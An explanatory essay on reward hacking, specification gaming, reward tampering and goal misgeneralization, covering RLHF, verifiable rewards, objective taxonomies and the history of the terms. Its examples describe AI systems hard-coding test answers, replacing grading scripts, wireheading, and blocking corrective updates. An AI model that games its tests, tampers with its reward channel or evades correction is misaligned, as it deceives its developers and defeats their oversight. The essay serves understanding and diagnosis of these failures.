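# Specification gaming, reward hacking, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization: how the terms differ and why it matters

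## What must one know about reward and training before comparing these terms?

Specification gaming, reward hacking, reward tampering and goal misgeneralization are names for ways a trained AI system can end up doing something its designers did not want. For instance, a coding assistant might make the tests pass without fixing the bug. The terms come mostly from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. They overlap enough that two careful writers can use different terms for the same incident. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a reward is, when a system receives one, and how it affects the system.

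### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that rates what happened. The agent's policy is the rule it has learned so far for mapping each situation to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, say 65°F. The action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy starts close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever behaviour earned reward, until it settles on a sensible rule, such as heating only below 70°F.

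The reward function is the rule that turns events into a number. For the thermostat, it is one line of code that somebody wrote. The designers look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

How the number changes the policy matters a good deal for the terms. In policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers commonly use on language models, the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The agent tries an action a in a situation s, a reward R arrives, and the simplest algorithm of the family changes the parameters by

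Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The update moves the policy in the direction that would make this action more probable in this situation, by an amount that depends on the reward and a fixed step size α. A large positive reward makes the action noticeably more likely next time, a zero reward leaves the policy unchanged, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

R is a multiplier in that formula, not an input to the policy, and the network need not predict it or contain any trace of it. The thermostat reads a temperature and operates a switch.

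Textbooks tend to blur the difference between what an agent pursues and how reward changes it. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard introduction, Sutton and Barto (2018) write that the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward", which sounds like a motive, though in the same paragraph they describe the reward signal's role in training as "the primary basis for altering the policy". Turner (2022) argued from this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose an agent in training gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, and the rewards alone cannot determine which of these the agent has come to pursue. Turner concluded that trained agents would not, in general, become "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably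 prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

That prediction is more contested than the mechanism. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The obvious candidates are algorithms that plan ahead using estimates of future reward, but a network trained by a simpler rule might also come to plan that way. Turner later limited his essay to policy-gradient methods without built-in planning. He had also not analysed pretrained language models, which are a difficult case for his argument because they are trained on a great deal of text about reward before they receive any. Either way, high reward in training shows that a policy produced the rewarded behaviour, but it takes separate evidence to show whether the system represents reward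 or acts for the sake of it.

### Training a language model

Reinforcement learning comes late in the training of a language model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the 2009 calendar. Instruction tuning trains such a model further, on sample requests with good replies, so that it responds to requests.

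For most of what people want from a chatbot, nobody can write down the reward function, so developers train one. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which is the usual choice, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. Only the difference between scores matters, and equal scores mean even odds. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with slight changes, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward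 model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because otherwise the optimizer tends to find text that scores well but reads badly.

Some tasks need no model of human taste because a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from such a check. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the typical check for code, which is whether the program passes all its unit tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The same survey explains GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples several attempts at one problem and rates each relative to the others. Lambert's two landmarks show how the method grew. Tülu 3, an open model, had a small final stage of RLVR on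 roughly 10,000 prompts, whereas DeepSeek R1 was trained with RLVR at large scale until performance stopped improving.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal proofs, factual look-ups and games among the checkable domains. The only failure mode it names for the method is answers that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. Tests try a finite number of inputs, so a program that just returns the expected values for those inputs earns the same reward of 1 as a program that works. A statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds that even where objective checking is possible, such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recounts that where no checkable answer exists, developers have turned to rubrics,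 which are lists of explicit criteria that break quality into parts. "Grader" here means whatever does the scoring, whether a set of tests, a program, a model or a person.

### Training, evaluation and deployment

The same grader can be used in training, evaluation and deployment. During training, its score is used to update the model's parameters. During evaluation, developers run the model with its parameters fixed and record the score. In deployment, people use the model, ordinarily with its parameters still fixed. A set of unit tests could serve as the reward in training, then as a benchmark, and later as part of a customer's project, but passing them changes the model only in training. A deployed coding agent may run the tests, read that three have failed and try again. The test results are then text in the agent's context, so they affect the rest of the session but don't change the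 parameters.

Training is not fully separate from evaluation and deployment, though, mostly because of decisions people make. Lambert describes how laboratories "hillclimb" on evaluations, adjusting the model step by step to do better on chosen benchmarks. Evaluation scores therefore shape the model through its developers' decisions, even when no algorithm feeds them back into training. Laboratories keep some evaluations out of this process as true tests, but outsiders do not know which. Benchmark questions also get into training data. The Tülu 3 team found that NuminaMath, a popular open training set, overlapped with the MATH benchmark, and that Evol-CodeAlpaca overlapped with the coding benchmark HumanEval. A company may also use its customers' conversations and ratings to train the next version. A behaviour that appears in deployment can therefore have been rewarded earlier, even if the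 model receives no reward at the time.

### Proxies and unfamiliar situations

A reward function usually measures a computable proxy for what its designers want, such as passed tests for working code or time on a site for reader satisfaction. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that used resemblance to past hires as a proxy for merit and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The general warning is Goodhart's law, whose popular version holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, Lambert explains, the reward model's score typically keeps climbing while real quality rises for a time and then falls. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. Here the model really does improve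 at the proxy, but the proxy is an imperfect measure of quality. He reports an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one reward model while tracking its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. Because both halves came from the same pool of judgements, the test could expose errors peculiar to one reward model but not a bias that the two shared.

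A policy can also fail because of distribution shift, the difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets afterwards. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) says that machine learning systems are often brittle when something unexpected happens, and recalls the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Less obvious failures are also possible. Suppose the thermostat has a clock and is trained during a month of cold nights and warm days. "Heat when the room is cold" and "heat at night" then earn the same reward. A thermostat that learned the second rule will heat a warm room on the first warm night, although every reward in training was correct and nothing deceived the grader. After a shift, a policy may lose its competence, or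 it may competently pursue something nobody asked for, which is harder to notice because it looks like skill. Rudner and Toner similarly argue that when objectives are badly specified, the worrying problems for people deciding whether to use a system are those that stay hidden in testing and emerge over long periods or at large scale.

### The four terms, provisionally

Specification gaming is scoring well under the objective as given without achieving the outcome the designers intended. In Rudner and Toner's example, a boat in a racing game earned points by looping endlessly in a harbour and never finished the race. Reward hacking, in its widest sense, is getting unintended reward by any route. Reward tampering is interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example by overwriting the stored score, so that the reward no longer reflects what it was meant to measure. Goal misgeneralization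 is competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations after training on correct feedback.

Authors use all four terms in different ways, and the meaning of "reward hacking" varies most. Some treat it as a synonym for specification gaming, and some include reward tampering in it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) applies it to the failures that come from optimizing a proxy reward, while people who write about language models often use it for any cheating on a task. A claim that a model "reward-hacked" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which meaning the writer intends.

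These terms matter partly because a model's behaviour alone does not show what caused a failure. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a function that converts dates, and the assistant writes code that recognizes the three dates in the test file and returns the expected answers. Anyone who reads the code can see the cheat, but not whether the fault lies in the objective, in the channel that delivered the reward, or in the goal the model learned. Perhaps the tests in training were weak, and code of this kind earned reward thousands of times. Or perhaps those tests were thorough and only working code ever passed them, but the model still learned to pursue passing tests, a goal that did no harm until it met a user with three test cases. Reward may also have had little to do with it, and an instruction to get the tests passing by evening may have been enough. Stricter tests in the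 next round of training may well fix the first case, but the second arose under tests that were already strict.

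## Did the objective, the reward channel or the learned goal fail?

The coding assistant that hard-coded three dates could have gone wrong at several points. One way to find the fault is to write down the objective at each stage, from what the designers wanted to what the system did, and see where the versions first differ.

### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three objectives, following Ortega, Maini and colleagues (2018). The ideal objective is a hypothetical one that describes the behaviour the designers want. The design objective is the one they actually use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system then does. For the thermostat with a clock, the ideal objective is a comfortable room, the design objective is the reward function that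 checks the temperature, and the revealed objective is heating at night.

A revealed objective only summarizes behaviour, so naming one does not imply that the system stores a goal internally. Shah and colleagues also make the revealed objective depend on the environment. For example, the thermostat's behaviour fitted two descriptions until the first warm night.

Under this scheme, a difference between the ideal and design objectives is specification gaming, and a difference between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization. Researchers often call the two "outer" and "inner" misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Neither scheme has a separate category for reward tampering.

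An earlier version of the scheme listed tampering as an example of a gap between design and revealed objectives, where Shah and colleagues would later put goal misgeneralization. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) adds a level between the two to pinpoint where tampering comes from. The design is a high-level description of what the system should execute, while the implementation is what actually runs, including the code of the agent and its environment. Tampering belongs to the gap between design and implementation because it exploits flaws in the running system, such as a bug that lets an agent overwrite its reward. The gap between implementation and revealed behaviour holds failures of robustness. Krakovna and Kumar later moved "mesa-optimization" there too, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to reach some objective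 of its own. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, so it makes sense to put the wider phenomenon in the same gap.

The implementation level covers more than tampering, though. A DeepMind post on specification gaming, which counts tampering as part of the problem, lists three challenges: capturing the human concept of a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and avoiding tampering. In a reply under the post, Krakovna placed the first at the design level and the other two at the implementation level. The post describes a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. By Krakovna's division, this is an implementation failure because the task rested on wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, even though the robot did nothing to its reward.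 To distinguish tampering from other implementation failures, it helps to follow the reward itself and compare three numbers.

### A sorting task with three scores

Suppose a model in training is asked to write a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The grader runs the function on ten fixed lists and compares the output with stored answers. The score is 1 if all ten match and 0 otherwise.

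The intended reward is the score the behaviour would get if the designers judged it by what they want, which here is a function that sorts any list. The reward as written is the score the implemented reward function gives when it runs unaltered on what really happened. The recorded reward is the number that reaches the training algorithm. The reward channel connects the world to the recorded reward and includes any sensors, human feedback, grading code and stored scores.

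| What the model does | Intended reward | Reward as written | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a function that sorts any list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard-codes the answers to the ten test lists | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces the grader with a script that always returns 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Learns to sort by absolute value, under a scorer that checks any list correctly, from training lists of positive numbers only | 1 in training, then 0 | 1 in training, then 0 | 1 in training, then nothing |

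Hard-coding exposes a fault in the objective. The grader ran as written, but ten matching answers are weaker evidence of sorting than its author assumed. When the model replaced the grader, the fault was in the reward channel, which let it swap out the script. The original script would have caught the failure, because it gives 0 to a function that returns its input unsorted.

In the last row, the model sorts lists itself, and the scorer gave every answer in training the correct reward. But the training lists contained only positive numbers, and sorting those by absolute value (size without the minus sign) gives the same result as sorting them properly. Later a user supplies 3, −5, 1, and the model returns 1, 3, −5 instead of −5, 1, 3. The scorer would give that answer a 0, but nobody is running it now that the model is in use.

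The hard-coding and replacement rows have precedents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes about programs that evolve by random variation and selection. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software this way, changed a broken sorting program to return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. That matches the hard-coding pattern of 0, 1, 1. In another case, an evolved program deleted the files that held the target output and received a perfect score. This is closer to replacing the grader, although the scorer's code was also at fault because it gave full marks when the answers were missing.

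This table does not match Krakovna and Kumar's levels exactly, as a bug in reward code shows. If a programmer intends to reward ascending order but types the comparison sign backwards, the design is correct by their definitions and the implementation is wrong. In the table, the bug is a fault in the objective because the reward as written is wrong, though it is not tampering under either scheme.

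### Three questions, in order

The columns suggest three questions to ask about a failure:

1. Did the reward function, as written, give high scores to behaviour that the designers did not want?
2. Did the recorded rewards match what the untouched function would have given?
3. If the rewards were right throughout training, does the system competently pursue something else when the situation changes?

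The order matters because a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback was correct. Until investigators have checked the objective and the reward channel, odd behaviour in a new situation might be what training rewarded. The first two questions therefore cover the training episodes as well as the incident that prompted the investigation.

To answer the first question, an investigator needs the reward code and the designers' judgement of examples of what it rewards. A description of the code may not be enough. DeepMind's post describes a robot that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead. According to the post, the reward was for the height of the red block's bottom face. One reader wondered why the robot had not put the upturned block on top of the blue one, which would have raised that face further. Krakovna answered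 that the robot received a fixed reward for grasping the block with its bottom face above 3 cm, so extra height earned nothing. The published description had made a complete exploit look like a partial one. When the reward comes from a trained reward model, there is no such rule to read, so an investigator has to collect high-scoring outputs and have people judge them afresh.

To answer the second question, an investigator can run a clean copy of the grader on the saved submissions and compare the results with the logged scores. A function that leaves lists unsorted will get 0 from the clean copy where the log shows 1. But matching scores don't prove that the channel was sound. A model that hard-codes the ten answers and also replaces the grader produces the same pattern, 0, 1, 1, as a model that only hard-codes them. Detecting the replacement requires a record of which process changed which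 file. For the same reason, finding a faulty objective is no reason to skip the second question. The clean copy also needs an accurate record of what happened. If a robot covered its camera, rerunning the original scorer on the saved images will reproduce the error.

The forum post *Outer vs inner misalignment* uses the original reward function as a shortcut for classifying failures. When a trained policy acts competently but undesirably in a new environment, the failure is outer misalignment if the original function gives the behaviour a high score, and inner misalignment if it gives a low one. The test classifies hard-coding and sorting by absolute value as expected. The replaced grader is harder to classify, because the recorded score is high but an untampered version of the function would give a low one. The post therefore puts tampering in its own category. It argues that tampering is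 unlikely to be a key part of why policies learn bad goals, because interfering with the physical reward is a complex strategy that mainly agents that already have bad goals would carry out.

The shortcut also works less well the more the new environment differs from the old one. The sorting scorer clearly extends to negative numbers, but "smallest first" doesn't determine whether the word "apple" belongs before the number 7. The post says that under large shifts there may be many reasonable ways to extend a reward function, which blurs the line between a bad objective and a badly generalized one. Another problem is that a score nobody computed during training cannot have shaped the model. The post's refined version therefore looks at what mainly caused the behaviour, either incorrect training rewards or the learner's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to settle on some rules over others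 that fit the training data equally well. One suggested measure is how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the rewards are more to blame. The post acknowledges that this classification is rough, since both factors contribute to everything a policy does.

To answer the third question, investigators first need the training data, to see which goals would have earned the same rewards. In the sorting example, a search of the lists would find no negative numbers. They then need to test the system in changed environments, where a low score could mean either that it learned the wrong goal or that it has lost its competence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to separate the two. In its maze environments, a mouse is supposed to find cheese, but it may learn to run to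 the corner in one environment or go for a dish in another. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if the real goal and the proxy goal require different behaviour. On these levels, the researchers measured both the true return, for reaching the cheese, and the proxy return, which the policy would have earned if the reward had been for reaching the corner or collecting the dish. They also measured performance on ordinary levels. The policies performed capably there, and the trends in proxy return on distinguishing levels mirrored those in true return. This suggests that the mice could still find their way but were heading for the wrong thing.

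The same checks work for sorting. The model should still handle positive lists, and on lists with negative numbers its answers should follow some other consistent order. A single test is rarely enough to identify that order. For example, the answer 1, 3, −5 fits both sorting by absolute value and putting negative numbers last. The list −7, 4, −2 distinguishes the two rules, because sorting by absolute value gives −2, 4, −7, while putting negative numbers last gives an answer that starts with 4.

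### Why a transcript is often not enough

Someone who sees only the answer 1, 3, −5 cannot tell which training history produced it. The scorer may have ignored minus signs and rewarded this mistake on thousands of training lists with negative numbers, which would be a fault in the objective. Or the scorer may have been right, but a later step recorded a 1 for every list containing a negative number. In that case the reward channel failed, and it would be tampering only if the model had caused the fault. Or, as in the table, the rewards may have been correct and the training lists may have contained no negative numbers, in which case the learned goal failed.

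Shah and colleagues ran into this problem with a real system, InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. They first suggested that training had mostly involved innocent questions, which were always best answered informatively, and that the model had carried this goal over to a harmful question. That would be goal misgeneralization. But the developers had told their labellers during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the labellers may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model did what the feedback rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, with some labellers preferring them and others not. Shah and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether the case counts as goal misgeneralization.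 The labels on harmful training questions might have settled it, but more examples of the model's answers would not have.

Even a complete record of training can fail to show which goal an agent learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct. If every training label is right, the agent may have learned to predict either the correct label or the label that the human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal on the training data. The paper calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may result in goal misgeneralization. Distinguishing the two policies requires code that the engineer would misjudge, and a transcript from this kind of training contains none.

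If a transcript shows a model overwriting the grading script, then the model interfered with the grader, whatever its reasons. The transcript does not show whether such behaviour had earned reward before, or whether the overwritten script was used in any training.

### The link to Goodhart's law

Krakovna and Kumar built their levels to connect these failures with Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four variants.

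In the regressional variant, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. In the extremal variant, optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. In the causal variant, an intervention changes the relationship, for instance when a teacher in charge of a school's results alters the grades. In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals causes the relationship to break down.

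Krakovna and Kumar matched these with their levels, which required adding another level, the "model specification". This is the best proxy available within a chosen formalism, such as the best reward function one can write over a given set of states.

| Gap between levels | Failures placed there | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal and model | The formalism cannot fully express what the designers want | Regressional |
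| Model and design | Specification gaming, harmful side effects | Extremal |
| Design and implementation | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation and revealed | Robustness failures, mesa-optimization | No single variant |

In the boat race, following the track was only a local maximum of the reward, and circling in the harbour scored higher. The reward was a reasonable guide to racing across ordinary ways of steering, but the optimizer found a strategy outside that range. Side effects are extremal in a different way. If the reward does not depend on whether a vase breaks, the intended behaviour ties for the top score with many careless ones, and the optimizer may produce any of them.

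Tampering has the causal structure U* → U ← W, where U* is the true objective, U is the proxy and W is something else that affects the proxy. In Krakovna and Kumar's example, an agent should deliver diamonds in an environment that also contains rocks. The agent changes the reward function so that rocks count, which raises U without increasing the number of diamonds delivered. In the sorting task, W is the grading script.

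The mapping is loose in several places, some of which Krakovna and Kumar point out. They were unsure whether the model specification separates regressional from extremal effects, because a poorly chosen formalism could be systematically wrong. The sorting task supports their doubt. If the formalism is "ten fixed lists with stored answers", no choice of lists can rule out hard-coding, so even the best proxy within it is open to extremal failure.

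They also could not assign adversarial effects to one level, since an adversary can exploit any difference between the ideal and the implementation. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful as a category. It adds, less confidently, that the term is defined by the agents involved, while at least the regressional and extremal variants have statistical definitions. This makes tampering hard to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the altered grades assumes that the teacher sets the measure. If the teacher is instead an agent working under somebody else's incentives, they treat it as a separate case, in the adversarial family. A model that replaces its grader could therefore count as causal, if one thinks of it as the designers' own optimizer, or as adversarial, if one thinks of it as a second party with its own aims.

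The Goodhart variants fit failures of the learned goal worst. When a model learned to sort by absolute value, its scorer always matched what the designers wanted, so there is no Goodhart effect in the reward. Krakovna and Kumar suggest that for mesa-optimization one can treat the model's own objective as the proxy, in which case any of the four variants may appear. Absolute value is then a proxy for true order that works for positive numbers but can fail when negative numbers are included, much like an extremal effect. But Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant requires selection pressure that pushes the system into the region where the proxy fails, whereas here a user entered a negative number.

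## How did the terms arise, and how did their meanings shift before language models?

The oldest of the terms, wireheading, comes from brain research. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a button that switched on the current. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. Doctors later saw similar effects in people with electrodes in their brains.

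AI researchers borrowed the word "wireheading" for an agent that takes direct control of its own reward signal. The agent could overwrite the reward itself or distort the observations that the reward function uses to calculate it. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a device for distorting observations, the "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own perceptions so that it appears to receive high reward. Later papers often cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for wireheading in general. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning, includes a small grid with one tile that lets an agent modify its sensors. Every observation then carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. Nothing else on the grid gives nearly as much reward, so a reward-maximizing agent that understands the tile should go there.

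These discussions were mostly about agents that, unlike a network trained with policy gradients, receive the reward as an input and plan to get more of it.

"Reward hacking" seems at first to have been little more than a synonym for "wireheading". In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues say that earlier work had mainly dealt with wireheading. They give its other names as "self-delusion", from Ring and Orseau, and "reward hacking", for which they cite a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

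### Reward hacking becomes the general term

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used "reward hacking" to mean cases where a designer's written objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but goes against the designer's intent. They called this "a generalization of the wireheading problem". Their main example is an office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it might switch off its vision or cover the messes with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans, it might make more messes.

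Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to several causes. Sensors show only part of the world, and complicated systems have bugs. A learned reward function may give absurdly high scores to odd inputs. Another cause is Goodhart's law, as when a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain. Some objectives create feedback loops, as when an advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular still. Finally, something physical has to compute the reward, so a board-game agent could in principle tamper with the sensor that counts its score. They reserved "wireheading" for this last case and thought it a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid. They worried most about systems in which a human supplies the reward, which would give the agent an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

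The breadth of the term "reward hacking" supported Amodei and colleagues' argument that the failures had common causes, which general methods might address. If every reward hack were just one designer's mistake, the remedy would be to write that objective more carefully, and machine learning researchers would have little to study. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues credited Amodei and colleagues with showing that the problem was not confined to wireheading and would probably affect much more limited systems.

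In 2016, Amodei and colleagues distinguished reward hacking from harmful side effects, such as broken vases, though both result from a wrong objective. They also separated it from failures that occur when the objective is right but the training data are inadequate, including failures after distribution shift. Goal misgeneralization would later belong in this last group, but they did not distinguish a system that breaks down in unfamiliar surroundings from one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal there.

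### Corruption, gaming and tampering

A year later Everitt and colleagues proposed "reward corruption" as the umbrella term. It covered four examples: the boat that circled for points instead of racing, a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and an agent that misreads its supervisor's actions as evidence of what the supervisor wants. The term is broader than "hacking" suggests, because the robot in the shower need not be doing anything clever.

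The mathematics makes no distinction between the four. Each state s has a true reward ṙ(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

r̂(s) = C_s(ṙ(s))

C raises the observed reward on the loop in the boat race, and wherever the agent controls the channel in wireheading. Of the three scores in the sorting task, this model keeps the intended reward and the recorded reward but omits the reward as written. Hard-coding ten answers and replacing the grader are therefore identical in this model, since each turns an intended reward of 0 into a recorded reward of 1.

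That loss of detail did not matter for Everitt and colleagues' question in 2017, which was whether an agent can learn the true reward from corrupt data. They proved that it cannot without further assumptions. Any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a possible twin in which each state's true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent has the same experience in both worlds and so behaves the same way, which means that the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Every agent's worst-case shortfall from the best policy is therefore at least half the worst-case shortfall of the worst possible agent. The robot in the shower, for example, cannot tell whether the corrupt reward is the shower's or the one for, say, baking cakes.

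"Reward gaming" appeared in the same year. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a suite of small test environments and asked, under that heading, how to build agents that do not "introduce or exploit errors in the reward function". The word "introduce" would take in an agent that corrupts its own reward function, so gaming in this sense was not clearly separate from tampering. (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which reruns the environments with language models, uses "reward hacking" for the suite's boat race.)

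Each environment in the suite has a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures how well the agent does what the designers want. An environment is a "specification problem" if the two functions differ and a "robustness problem" if they are identical. Reward gaming was classed as a specification problem and distribution shift as a robustness problem. This division roughly matches the later one between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, although robustness problems also included plain incompetence.

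The split between reward gaming and reward tampering came in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which kept "reward hacking" as the general term for getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. A footnote equates reward hacking with reward corruption. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to some undesired behaviour. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, for example with the human feedback, the observations that the reward model uses, the model's code or the memory register that holds the result.

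Leike and colleagues separated gaming from tampering because they expected the remedies to differ. Their example of gaming comes from Atari games, where researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score plummeted. A more accurate reward model would in principle fix that. Their example of tampering is a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program a higher score for itself. A more accurate reward model would not stop an agent that bypasses it, so the designers would have to secure the software and hardware instead. Leike and colleagues admitted that existing examples of tampering were somewhat contrived and that tampering might not matter in practice if engineers followed good design principles.

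Two years later, DeepMind's post on specification gaming grouped the two together again. It used "task specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward function. Designers often assume that the agent cannot affect the specification. But every specification exists physically, as code on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, so an agent that acts in the real world may be able to change it. The post's example is a traffic system that should give useful directions but could also nudge its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. On this view, tampering exploits a false assumption made by the designers, as the sliding robot did.

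Everitt, Hutter and colleagues then wrote about tampering alone. They say reward hacking, reward corruption and specification gaming all concern unintended reward "for any reason". They define reward tampering more narrowly, as inappropriate influence on the reward process, and exclude gaming from it. They divide tampering into two kinds, influencing the implemented reward function and influencing the information that goes into it. Wireheading, in the sense of changing the reward program or its output, is an example of the first kind, and Ring and Orseau's delusion box is an example of the second.

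The term "tampering" also came to cover more than wireheading, including interference with the feedback that trains a reward function. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which makes its reward always maximal. Preventing a legitimate update counts too, so an agent could tamper without touching the reward signal, by avoiding the person who would have corrected its reward function.

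By 2022 the vocabulary was loose enough for one paper to appear under two titles. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. The conference proceedings print the same paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but the abstract still presents a definition of "reward hacking". The paper treats tampering as a special case of what it defines, whereas the 2018 definitions exclude tampering from reward gaming.

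Later papers did not settle the definition of reward hacking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Skalse and colleagues for defining it as gaining high reward by exploiting reward misspecification. This sounds narrower, but the paper counts bugs in the training environment as misspecification. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) contrasts wireheading with reward hacking because the remedies differ, but in the same passage calls wireheading a subset of reward hacking.

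### From inner alignment to goal misgeneralization

"Goal misgeneralization", the term for failures of the learned goal, has a separate history. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016. Writers at the time used terms such as "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers", and "inner alignment" was in use by 2018.

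That year Leike, Krueger and colleagues also described a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model and the reward function an agent appears to be optimizing, as inferred from its behaviour by a perfect method. The gap could arise even with a correct reward model, but many of the reasons they gave were ordinary training problems, such as overly sparse rewards, training that stalls early, or too little exploration. The term therefore covered incompetent agents as well as agents that competently pursued the wrong goal.

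Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described a narrower problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A training algorithm searches for parameters that score well on the base objective, such as expected reward. The resulting model might itself be a program that searches, guided by an objective represented inside it. They call such a program a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal objective the mesa-objective. They hoped the term would replace "optimization daemon", which they thought was misleading and which suggested human-like agency.

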